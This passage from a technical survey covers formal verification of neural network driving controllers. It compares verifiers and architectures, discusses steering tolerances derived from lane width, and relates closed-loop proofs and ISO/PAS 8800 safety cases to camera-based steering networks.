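For a steering angle, converting the output to classes mainly helps with tools that accept only classes, such as many adversarial attacks. With the added layers described earlier, these attacks can search networks that are too large to verify, but they can miss violations. In a test on three digit classifiers, a leading attack with 20 starting points found fewer than half of the 60 violations that Neurify had found.

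Converting the network's output to classes doesn't help if a verifier can't process the original network, because the unsupported layers remain. If the verifier already accepts numerical limits, the conversion only discards the margin between the output and the limit.

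## How results differ between network architectures

A verifier may prove a steering tolerance for one network but not for another trained on the same images. The second network may be less stable, meaning its output actually varies more. But the failure may instead come from the verifier, which may have calculated looser bounds for the second network or been unable to process one of its layers.

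Looser bounds can separate even two networks that always give the same output. For an input x between 0 and 1, let

network A = 2·ReLU(x)

network B = 5·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x)

Networks A and B both steer by exactly 2x degrees. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 degrees for network A. For network B, it adds the ranges 0 to 5 and −3 to 0, which gives −3 to 5 degrees. If the steering angle must stay within 3 degrees of a reference of 0, interval arithmetic can prove this for network A only. Linear envelopes prove it for both because they preserve the dependence on x.

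The tool's response helps to tell the causes apart:

| Response | What it shows about the output | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample that the real network reproduces | It leaves the tolerance | Already settled |
| "Unknown", a time-out or a lack of memory | Nothing yet | An attack, tighter bounds or a complete verifier |
| An error about an unsupported operation | Nothing | A tool that supports the operation |

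In the DNNF tests, attacks found violations in the full DAVE network, and Neurify ran out of memory on it. None of the four verifiers could process DroNet's residual blocks.

### R4V: shrinking a network until a verifier can handle it

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* presents R4V, a tool that replaces a large network with a smaller one. R4V first changes the architecture by dropping layers, removing units from a layer, shrinking the input image or removing the shortcut from a residual block. It then trains the new network to reproduce the original's outputs, a method called distillation. This training took about 11 hours per network.

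The researchers wrote ten steering properties for DAVE-2. Each property lets every pixel value of a test image change by up to 2 and requires the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the human label. Using the label keeps the property the same for every network. For DroNet, they wrote ten similar steering properties and ten that require the collision prediction to stay in the same class. Each check could take up to 24 hours.

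| Network and verifier | Result for the original | Change to the architecture | Result for the smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Reluplex | could not process convolutional layers | no convolutional layers | 10 of 10 proved |
| DAVE-2, Neurify | 10 unknown | three convolutional and two fully connected layers dropped | 10 of 10 proved |
| DroNet, ERAN | could not process residual blocks | first layers and two residual blocks dropped, last shortcut removed | 8 of 20 proved, 12 "false" |
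| DroNet, Planet | 20 ran out of time or memory | first layers and two residual blocks dropped, input cut to 10 by 10 pixels | 1 proved, 2 violated, 17 ran out of time or memory |

The 12 "false" verdicts are doubtful. The researchers only checked whether ERAN's bounds lay within the limits, so some or all of the 12 may be undecided.

For DAVE-2, the researchers also searched for a version close to the original that Neurify could verify in under three hours per property. They counted a version as close if the mean squared difference between its outputs and the original's was below 0.01.

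| Layers dropped from DAVE-2 | Neurons | Difference from the original | Neurify's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| Two fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| Two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 time-out |
| Four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| Four fully connected | 81,345 | 0.008 | could not process |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved |

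Dropping two fully connected layers changes all ten verdicts from "unknown" to "proved", although it removes only 1.5% of the neurons. Dropping two convolutional layers removes more neurons (5.7%) but leaves four properties undecided, so the number of neurons does not explain these results.

Neurify spent almost 11 hours on one of the original network's properties and still returned "unknown", so lack of time alone doesn't explain the failure. Neurify's bounds may loosen with every extra layer, which would fit the finding by Ghalan and colleagues that depth widens the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times at an equal number of neurons. Another possible explanation is that the retrained network steers more smoothly than the original. Without a counterexample for the original, the results can't show which explanation is right.

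The ten proofs for the smallest network may mean very little, because the network may output nearly the same steering angle for every image. R4V produced three versions of DAVE-2 without convolutional layers: one with 11 neurons, one with 161 and the larger one that Reluplex verified. All three differ from the original by 0.062, as would be expected if each had learned a nearly constant output. The study does not report whether this happened. A constant output is perfectly stable and stays within 10 degrees of the label on any road that is straight enough, but a network that produces it cannot follow a bend.

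### Why the proof does not carry over to the original

A proof about one of these smaller networks doesn't apply to DAVE-2, however similar their outputs are on average. One version has a mean squared difference of 0.003 from the original. If one image in 100 accounted for the whole difference, the two outputs for that image would be √0.3 ≈ 0.55 apart. On the Udacity scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, that is 13.7 degrees, which exceeds the tolerance. The average also covers only recorded images, while the property covers every altered image in the region.

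To transfer the proof to the original network, an engineer would need a number d such that the two networks' outputs differ by at most d degrees on every image in the region. The original's output would then stay within 10 + d degrees of the label. But finding d requires bounding the original network's behaviour over the region, which the verifier could not do. The proof is still useful if the smaller network steers the car, as R4V's developers intend.

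Even a small change to the weights requires new checks. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) studied networks that engineers fine-tune after verification, keeping the same layers but slightly changing the weights. The original proof provides a set of possible values for each layer. The proof carries over if every layer of the new network maps the previous layer's set into its own, and the last layer produces only safe outputs.

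Each of these checks involves a single layer, so they can run in parallel. In tests with a one-tenth-scale car, reusing the proof took as little as 0.16% of the original verification time. If a check fails, the property may still hold, but proving it requires a new argument. R4V's networks have different layers from the original, so their sets do not correspond one to one to the original's.

### Motion predictors trained on the same data

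A solver that finds a network's exact maximum output avoids the uncertainty that loose bounds introduce. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) used one on six networks that suggest motorway manoeuvres. Each network receives 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles and the road, and outputs a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration.

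The property requires the mean suggested leftward velocity to stay below a limit whenever a vehicle is on the left. The researchers encoded each network as a mixed-integer program and searched for the highest velocity it could output in that situation. The network names appear to give the number of hidden layers and the number of units in each.

| Network | Highest velocity to the left (m/s) | Time |
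|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | not found; proved never above 3 | time-out; 3.1 hours for the proof |

All six networks were trained on the same data, yet the 4 × 25 network can suggest moving left 4.5 times as fast as the 4 × 20 network. These values are exact, so the networks do behave differently. With a limit of 1 m/s, the first two networks would pass and the next three would fail. Cheng and colleagues report that some of their networks can't guarantee the property, but they don't state the limit they used.

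For the 4 × 60 network, the solver ran out of time looking for the maximum but could prove a limit of 3 m/s, so whether it times out depends on the question as well as the network.

The study does not report the networks' prediction accuracy, so a low maximum isn't necessarily a good sign. A network that rarely predicts lane changes would also have a low maximum.

### Racing-car controllers from two learning algorithms

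Networks with identical layers can also differ because of how they were trained. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, to train controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car in a hallway with right-angled turns. The car's LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the nearest wall along many laser rays, and the controller turns these distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. With both algorithms, a simulated car received a reward for every step without a crash. TD3 modifies DDPG to make training more stable.

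The property to verify is that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. The tool Verisig traces every position the car could reach, using mathematical models of the car and the sensor. It splits the starting range into parts 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower if the bounds become too loose.

Each controller has two hidden layers:

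| Algorithm | Units per layer | Rays | Controllers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 3 | 2 proved, 1 unfinished |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 3 | 3 unfinished |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 | 3 proved |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 | 2 proved, 1 tool crash |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 | 98 of 100 parts proved |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 1 | unfinished |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 2 | 2 unfinished |

With 21 rays, Verisig completed proofs for five of the six TD3 controllers but only two of the six DDPG controllers. With 41 rays, it nearly finished verification, but two parts were still running after 24 hours. A typical LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays.

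Part of the difference between the algorithms seems to be real. In simulation, two of the DDPG controllers took very different paths when their starting points changed slightly, while two TD3 controllers did not. Verisig found no counterexamples, and an unfinished proof does not show that a controller would crash.

Larger networks were sometimes easier to verify than smaller ones. Among the TD3 controllers that were verified, analysing the network for each part of the starting range took about 200 and 355 seconds for the two with 128 units per layer, and 550 to 850 seconds for the three with 64. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large, smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

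Verisig spent only about a tenth of the verification time on the network and the rest on the models of the car and the sensor. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray might hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to follow both possibilities. The limit of about 40 rays therefore comes largely from the sensor model.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway, running each one ten times with most reflective surfaces covered. The seven controllers with proofs avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs, and the five without proofs did so in 45 of 50. Both groups succeeded in about 90% of runs, so the controllers without proofs did not perform noticeably worse.

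When the researchers uncovered the reflective surfaces, some rays bounced away and the sensor reported open space where there was a wall. The TD3 controllers avoided the walls in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for DDPG. The proofs for two of the DDPG controllers assume that the sensor measures every distance correctly, and those two controllers avoided the walls in only 2 of their 20 runs.

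### A residual network compared with NVIDIA's design

Tools that support residual blocks let researchers compare residual networks with simpler ones. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) makes this comparison for two steering networks trained on images from the CARLA simulator. One follows NVIDIA's design, and the other is ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers.

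A separate network was trained to compress each image into eight numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The reconstructing half was then attached to the front of each steering network. The input region is a set of these eight-number codes, so α,β-CROWN has to handle eight inputs instead of the 5,120 pixels of an 80 by 64 image. The proof covers only images that the reconstructing half can produce.

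Two of the five properties require the network to steer in the correct direction. The other three require the steering value to stay between −0.4 and −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows how many properties each network satisfied:

| Images | NVIDIA's design | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
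| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | 3 of 5 |
| Blur of 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur of 5–6 pixels | not tested | 5 of 5 |

Parameshwaran and Wang conclude that ResNet18 is more robust than NVIDIA's design. All three of the NVIDIA network's failures concern the property for steering values between 0.1 and 0.4. The paper gives no counterexamples, so the network may have failed only because the bounds were too loose. The paper doesn't report how accurately either network steers. Its text states that ResNet18 fails under the strongest blur, which contradicts its table.

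The two networks may not have been verified over the same regions. According to the paper's formula, the region for each steering range comes from images on which the controller itself steers within that range, so two controllers that steer differently would get different regions. The study does show that a verifier can now prove properties of a residual steering network, at least one with eight inputs. α,β-CROWN took less than two seconds for every property it proved.

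Recurrent networks and transformers raise further difficulties. A recurrent controller carries values from earlier frames, so the input region has to cover either a sequence of images or the possible carried-over values. Transformers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the image, which can loosen the bounds considerably. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.

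### What a fair comparison needs

Two networks should be compared on the same property, with the same reference output and tolerance. If the reference is each network's own output, the permitted output range differs between them. R4V avoids this by using the label as the reference.

Comparing networks also requires using the same input region, which is difficult when they take images of different sizes. When R4V shrank DroNet's input from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10, the number of input values that could change fell from 40,000 to 100. An engineer can define the perturbation on the original camera image and include the resizing step in the analysis, so that the verifier checks both networks against the same image changes.

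Time limits, computers and settings can also affect how many properties are proved. The version of DAVE-2 without two of its fully connected layers needed just under three hours per property. With a one-hour limit, it might have looked no better than the original. Researchers can't always use the same verifier for both networks, since Verisig accepts only smooth activation functions, while Reluplex and Neurify require ReLU.

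The networks should also steer about equally well, because a network can become more stable by ignoring the road. If their accuracy differs, the comparison should report it alongside the proofs. Each architecture should be trained several times. Of the three DDPG controllers with 64 units per layer, two have proofs and one does not, so training only one could have given either result. Cheng and colleagues list only one network of each size, so it is unclear how much of the variation in their table is due to size and how much to chance.

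Reporting a range for the largest deviation is more informative than counting proofs. Suppose attacks and bounds together place one network's largest deviation between 3 and 4 degrees and another's between 5 and 8. The second network then varies more. If its range were 3.5 to 8 degrees, the difference might come entirely from loose bounds.

### Tolerances that favour the less accurate network

A tolerance based on a network's own error breaks the requirement to use the same property. *DeepTest* and SDLV both use such a tolerance. Suppose it is √5 times the root mean square error, as in the main SDLV experiment, and there is no separate limit in degrees:

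| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 1° | 2° |
| Error-based tolerance | 2.2° | 4.5° |
| Largest deviation from the label over the region | 2.5° | 4° |
| Result with the error-based tolerance | violated | holds |
| Result with a fixed tolerance of 3° | holds | violated |

Network B is less accurate than network A and its output deviates further from the label, yet B passes and A fails. If all of a network's errors doubled, its tolerance would also double, and the same images would pass. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how large the errors are.

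In the R4V study, the mean squared error against the labels is 0.008 for DAVE-2 and 0.021 for DroNet. On the Udacity scale, the same multiple, √5 times the root mean squared error, gives tolerances of 5 degrees for DAVE-2 and 8.1 for DroNet, which is 1.6 times as wide. Shrinking a network could have an even larger effect. If the 11-neuron version of DAVE-2 has a mean squared error of about 0.06, its tolerance would be 13.7 degrees. The study avoided these differences by using 10 degrees for every network.

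SDLV also caps the tolerance in degrees, which limits the bias in favor of less accurate networks. If two networks' error-based limits both exceed this cap, the networks get the same tolerance. Otherwise, the less accurate network gets a larger one.

Wu and colleagues tested SDLV and its successor only on NVIDIA's design, so their results don't show how either rule would rank different architectures. The successor's safe interval also depends on the network, because it runs from the network's prediction to a critical angle. If the critical angle is 5 degrees, a network that predicts 4 degrees for an image gets an interval 1 degree wide, while a network that predicts −3 degrees for the same image gets one 8 degrees wide.

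An engineer who wants to keep an error-based tolerance can calculate it once, from the most accurate network, and apply it to all the others. In the table above, both networks would then have a tolerance of 2.2 degrees and would fail.

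## From single frames to a vehicle that stays in its lane

A car's position depends on a whole sequence of steering commands, so a steering tolerance for a single image does not determine where the car ends up. Suppose the tolerance is 2 degrees, and a car with a 3-metre wheelbase travels at 20 miles an hour with 67 centimetres to spare on each side. If the network keeps steering 2 degrees too far left, the car crosses the lane marking after 1.2 seconds. The same tolerance also allows the network to steer 2 degrees too far left for one command of 0.2 seconds and 2 degrees too far right for the next, which leaves the car less than 4 centimetres to the left and pointing straight ahead again.

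Each command also changes the next image. When the car drifts left, the lane appears further to the right, and a good network steers back. The car can therefore stay in its lane despite some errors that exceed the tolerance. But drifting can produce off-centre views that were rare in training and lie outside every verified region, and the network's errors may grow on those views.

Open-loop verification checks the network alone, while closed-loop verification also includes the vehicle's motion. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that open-loop tools had verified some properties of networks for the aircraft system ACAS X, yet later work found flight paths on which the same networks' advice led to near mid-air collisions.

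Closed-loop tools such as Verisig, which analyzed 7 seconds of a racing car's motion, need a model of what the sensor measures from every position the car could reach. Such a model is very hard to write for a camera. Ghalan and colleagues avoid needing one by checking recorded frames and using the car's motion only to set the tolerance.

### A steering limit from the width of the lane

In their September 2026 study, Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks to steer a Tesla Model 3 in the simulator CARLA. The car drove at a constant 20 miles an hour and received five steering commands a second. Two networks were trained for a highway and two for an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, one network learned from clear conditions only, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. Whenever a network strayed during training, a conventional controller supplied the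 correct command, so the training images included off-centre views.

The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. To increase capacity, the researchers widened the layers instead of adding new ones, because extra depth loosens the bounds.

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. To convert this distance into a steering angle, the researchers used the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. At speed v, with wheelbase L and a small steering angle δ in radians, the car turns at a rate of about vδ/L. A constant steering error Δδ then has these effects:

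heading error after t seconds = (v/L) · Δδ · t

sideways speed = v · heading error

sideways offset after T seconds = v²T²/(2L) · Δδ

The limit is the error that uses up all the spare room, written CTE for cross-track error. The network outputs steering as a fraction of the maximum angle δ_max, so the limit is also divided by δ_max:

δ_tol = 2L · CTE/(v²T²δ_max).

With L = 3.005 m, CTE = 0.668 m, v = 8.94 m/s, T = 1.85 s and δ_max = 70 degrees (1.222 radians), δ_tol is 0.0120 as a fraction of δ_max, which is the limit of about 0.84 degrees quoted earlier.

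T is the only value that does not come directly from the car, the road or the chosen speed. It stands for how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the steering bias at which laps began to fail, and kept the same value for the arterial road.

The formula squares both T and the speed, so each has a large effect on the limit. With T = 1 second, the limit would be 2.9 degrees. At 60 miles an hour with the original T, it would be 0.09 degrees, so certificates for a highway at 20 miles an hour provide little assurance about normal highway driving.

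### Every strength of fog, averaged over the road

The input region at each checked position is the blend introduced in the first section, between a clear frame and a degraded frame that the simulator rendered from exactly the same viewpoint:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a standard formula for fog. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. They also considered a collection of real photographs, but its clear and degraded views came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that two fixed frames can't represent.

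They used CROWN, the linear bound propagation method described earlier, and divided the range of s into 16 sub-intervals to keep the bounds tight. With only four sub-intervals, the bound for one test case was 1.07 times the limit. Optimising the slopes of the linear envelopes took far longer and gained almost nothing.

For each position p, the verifier bounds the deviation Δ_p(s), which is the steering on the blended frame minus the steering on the clear one. The criterion then averages over all P positions:

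average bias = (Δ₁(s₁) + … + Δ_P(s_P))/P.

A network passes if this average stays between −δ_tol and δ_tol for every choice of strengths, even when the strengths differ between positions. Each deviation depends only on its own strength, so the largest possible average is the average of the largest deviations.

Ghalan and colleagues note that ten strengths at each of the 133 positions on the arterial road would give 10¹³³ combinations, too many for anyone to drive. For the average bias, though, 1,330 evaluations of the network would be enough to find the worst one, because the positions are independent. The real advantage of the bounds is that they also cover every strength between the ten.

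The researchers chose an average because a steering error that reverses within a few frames barely affects the car's path. They had first judged networks by their worst single frame, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly. It also ranked two test cases in the wrong order, which changing the threshold can't correct.

### Ten matches out of twelve

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table leaves out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

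| Road | Training conditions | Test condition | Furthest from lane centre | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | clear only | night | left the lane | not certified |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left the lane | not certified |
| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | certified |
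| Arterial | clear only | fog | left the lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left the lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left the lane | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | certified |

The verdict matches the driving in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, fog and night for the arterial network trained on all four conditions, the network stayed in its lane but was not certified. Its average bias stayed within the limit at every strength applied uniformly to the whole road, but when the strength varied from position to position, the bias reached 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. Tighter bounds would not have helped, because the network actually produces these outputs. Real fog can be patchy,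 but patches that all push the steering the same way are probably rare.

The low-sun example in the first section used the arterial network trained only on clear conditions. Its average bias was 0.37 times the limit when the low sun was at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at 60%. Fog gave a similar result, with 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at 41%. The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, and Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the violations at intermediate strengths.

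That explanation doesn't fit the test, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average bias was within the limit. Something else must have taken it out of the lane. The researchers have not yet driven laps at the intermediate strengths, so nobody knows whether the predicted failures occur there.

Comparing the bias with the laps, both at full strength, changes which cases agree. The fog and night cases for the network trained on all four conditions now match, but the fog and low-sun cases for the clear-only network do not. The new mismatches are more worrying because the car left its lane even though its average bias was acceptable. The highway network trained only on clear conditions seems to be another example in low sun, since its bias exceeded the limit only when the strength varied along the road.

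### Where the average can mislead

The highway results are weak evidence for the criterion because the researchers used that road to choose T. The arterial road is the independent test, and there the verdict matched in four of six cases. Ghalan and colleagues answer that every highway verdict stays the same across a 1.7-fold range of T, which changes the limit nearly threefold, so they did not need to tune T finely. They add that the range includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver, but human reactions have little bearing on a network that steers five times a second.

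Averaging over a whole lap can also hide large errors if they cancel out or are brief. If a network steered 3 degrees too far left for half the lap and 3 degrees too far right for the other half, its average bias would be zero, but the car would leave its lane after about a second. On the arterial road, the deviations at seven positions in a row, or about 11 seconds of driving, could average almost 16 degrees without breaking the limit, provided the other 126 were zero. Errors like these on the bends might explain why the clear-only network left its lane.

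An average over a few seconds would be closer to the derivation, which assumes a constant error for 1.85 seconds. But the researchers checked only every eighth control step, so the checked positions are 1.6 seconds and 14 metres apart. A 1.85-second window would contain only one or two of them, and the bounds do not cover the frames in between.

The limit also leaves all the spare room for the disturbance, but the networks' own steering errors use some of it even in clear weather. The arterial network trained on all four conditions strayed up to 0.40 metres from the centre on a clear day. If fog then pushed the car further in the same direction, only 0.27 metres would remain, and the limit would fall to 0.34 degrees.

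The average also ranks cases wrongly, which is partly why Ghalan and colleagues rejected the worst-frame test. This network received a certificate in low sun, where it used practically all of the spare room, but not at night, where it used less than half.

Blended images may not look like real weather either. In fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If dense fog leaves 1% of the contrast of a distant lane marking, fog of half the density leaves 10%. A half-strength blend leaves about 50%, so it shows the marking much more clearly than real fog would. Because both end frames come from the simulator, the network's reaction is right at full strength, but the paper does not compare the blends with rendered fog of intermediate density.

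Results also differed between the two roads, which the researchers attribute to the roads themselves. They trained 16 more networks for the arterial road on all four conditions. These drove 83 laps under a stricter driving test and none passed, so the network in the table may be better than most.

### Deriving the tolerance from a proof about the vehicle

Another approach starts with a proof that the vehicle is safe and derives the network's tolerance from it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, give a small example of a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. At each step, a network reads the car's sideways position and changes its sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each reading is off by at most 0.25. The network has to satisfy

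|output − (previous reading − 2 · current reading)| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. This is a tolerance property with τ = 1.25 and a reference output that depends on the input.

The 1.25 follows from the motion of the car. If the position changes at each step by the velocity plus the wind speed, substituting the network's output gives

next position = change in wind + deviation from the reference − 2 · current sensor error + previous sensor error.

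The size of this sum is less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres, which is half the width of the road. The car is therefore still on the road after the step, and the same argument applies to every later step. Once a verifier has proved the tolerance for the network, the car never leaves the road in this model.

VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues introduced, extends this reasoning to continuous motion:

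1. An engineer describes the vehicle's motion with differential equations and writes a control envelope, which is a rule that gives the permitted commands in each situation.
2. The engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every control cycle.
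3. A program called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current situation to the permitted outputs.
4. A verifier checks that the network's output satisfies the formula in every situation covered by the invariant.

The last step is an open-loop check, but Teuber and colleagues prove that it guarantees safety indefinitely. Each permitted command leads to another situation that the invariant covers, so the check applies again in the next cycle.

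Their main example is adaptive cruise control, where a network chooses the acceleration of a car behind another one. If p is the gap, v the rate at which it changes and B the strongest braking, the invariant is

p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp.

This means emergency braking can still prevent a collision. With B = 5 m/s² and a gap of 40 metres, the car may approach at up to 20 m/s. It may keep its speed for another cycle of length T only if 2B(p + Tv) > v². At 20 m/s and T = 0.1 seconds, the left side is 380 and the right side is 400, so the car has to brake.

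Such formulas contain squares and products, but most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Mosaic, the second method in the same paper, encloses each curve between straight segments and divides the inputs so that the verifier never analyses the same region twice. An existing verifier then checks the resulting linear inequalities. If it reports a possible violation, another solver checks the original formula exactly in the surrounding region, which is practical because the network is linear there. Mosaic is therefore sound and complete for piecewise linear networks.

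Teuber and colleagues tested a cruise control network with four layers of 64 ReLU units. It produced unsafe accelerations for about 3% of inputs, and some of these led to crashes. They trained it further, starting more of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. Their tool then needed about two minutes to prove it safe for unlimited time, except at very small gaps, where a backup brake would have to take over. A closed-loop tool took almost 12 minutes to prove the network safe for 0.1 seconds, and only for 0.009% of the situations.

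They also trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. The network was vulnerable to particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the simulator almost never produced.

### What the unlimited guarantee assumes

The cruise control proof assumes that the car ahead drives at a constant speed and that the network receives the exact gap and relative speed. It also sets maximum braking at 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than a car's brakes can deliver.

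*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a more realistic model, in which the car ahead can accelerate or brake and the controlled car's braking power can vary. Both cars stay in a single straight lane. The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating, so its output is a class rather than a continuous command. When the car ahead braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs, because its training had rarely included hard braking. There were no crashes when a monitor derived from the proof replaced unsafe choices.

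They then trained a second network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes.

The simulator did not always match the model. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action could make the car speed up, so Prebet and colleagues had to change the configuration before their proof applied. They also found a few crashes that the model ruled out. These disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps.

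The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified was for aircraft collision avoidance and had 270 ReLU units, compared with up to 101,888 in the CARLA study. Its inputs were a few numbers such as height and speed. To use VerSAILLE on a network like DAVE-2, an engineer would need a reliable description of all the images the camera might record from each position, which VerSAILLE does not provide. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) add in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that such guarantees ignore rounding errors.

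### How a proof fits into a safety case

A carmaker can use such results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives guidance on these arguments for AI in production vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. ISO notes that the document does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so engineers have to justify their own choice of tolerance and verifier.

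*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI component. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through this translation for a network that detects stop signs. He starts with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. He then uses the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs before it reacts to derive a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

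The 0.84-degree limit serves the same purpose for steering. But a requirement that covers only a percentage of frames would suit a steering network less well. The software behind a stop-sign detector combines many frames, so it can tolerate an occasional miss, but a steering command moves the car immediately. Fog that biases the steering in one frame will also tend to bias it in the next.

Ghalan and colleagues present their certificates as only one part of a safety case. For the arterial network in low sun, for example, the certificate supports the claim that no blend of the recorded frames causes an average bias above 0.84 degrees. The carmaker would need other evidence that the blends resemble real conditions, that a small average bias keeps the car in its lane and that the simulator represents the real car. A VerSAILLE proof would replace the argument about average bias, but the carmaker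 would still have to show that the model of the vehicle, brakes and sensors is accurate.

Failed proofs are useful too. According to Hawkins, developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must report when a component meets its requirements for only part of its input space. Counterexamples from failed proofs help identify the conditions where the component fails, and the carmaker can then retrain the network or restrict where the car may drive itself.

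Newer standards may help with some of the missing evidence. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on an ISO standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy, which matters for a study run entirely in CARLA. Experts from China and the United States are leading work on another standard, which is meant to turn general AI safety principles into measurable limits. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), one of the researchers involved gives a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

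At five commands a second, 10,000 hours of driving involve 180 million steering commands. A proof can cover far more situations than road tests, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. To calculate one, the carmaker would also have to estimate how often the car encounters conditions outside the proof and how often it fails in them.
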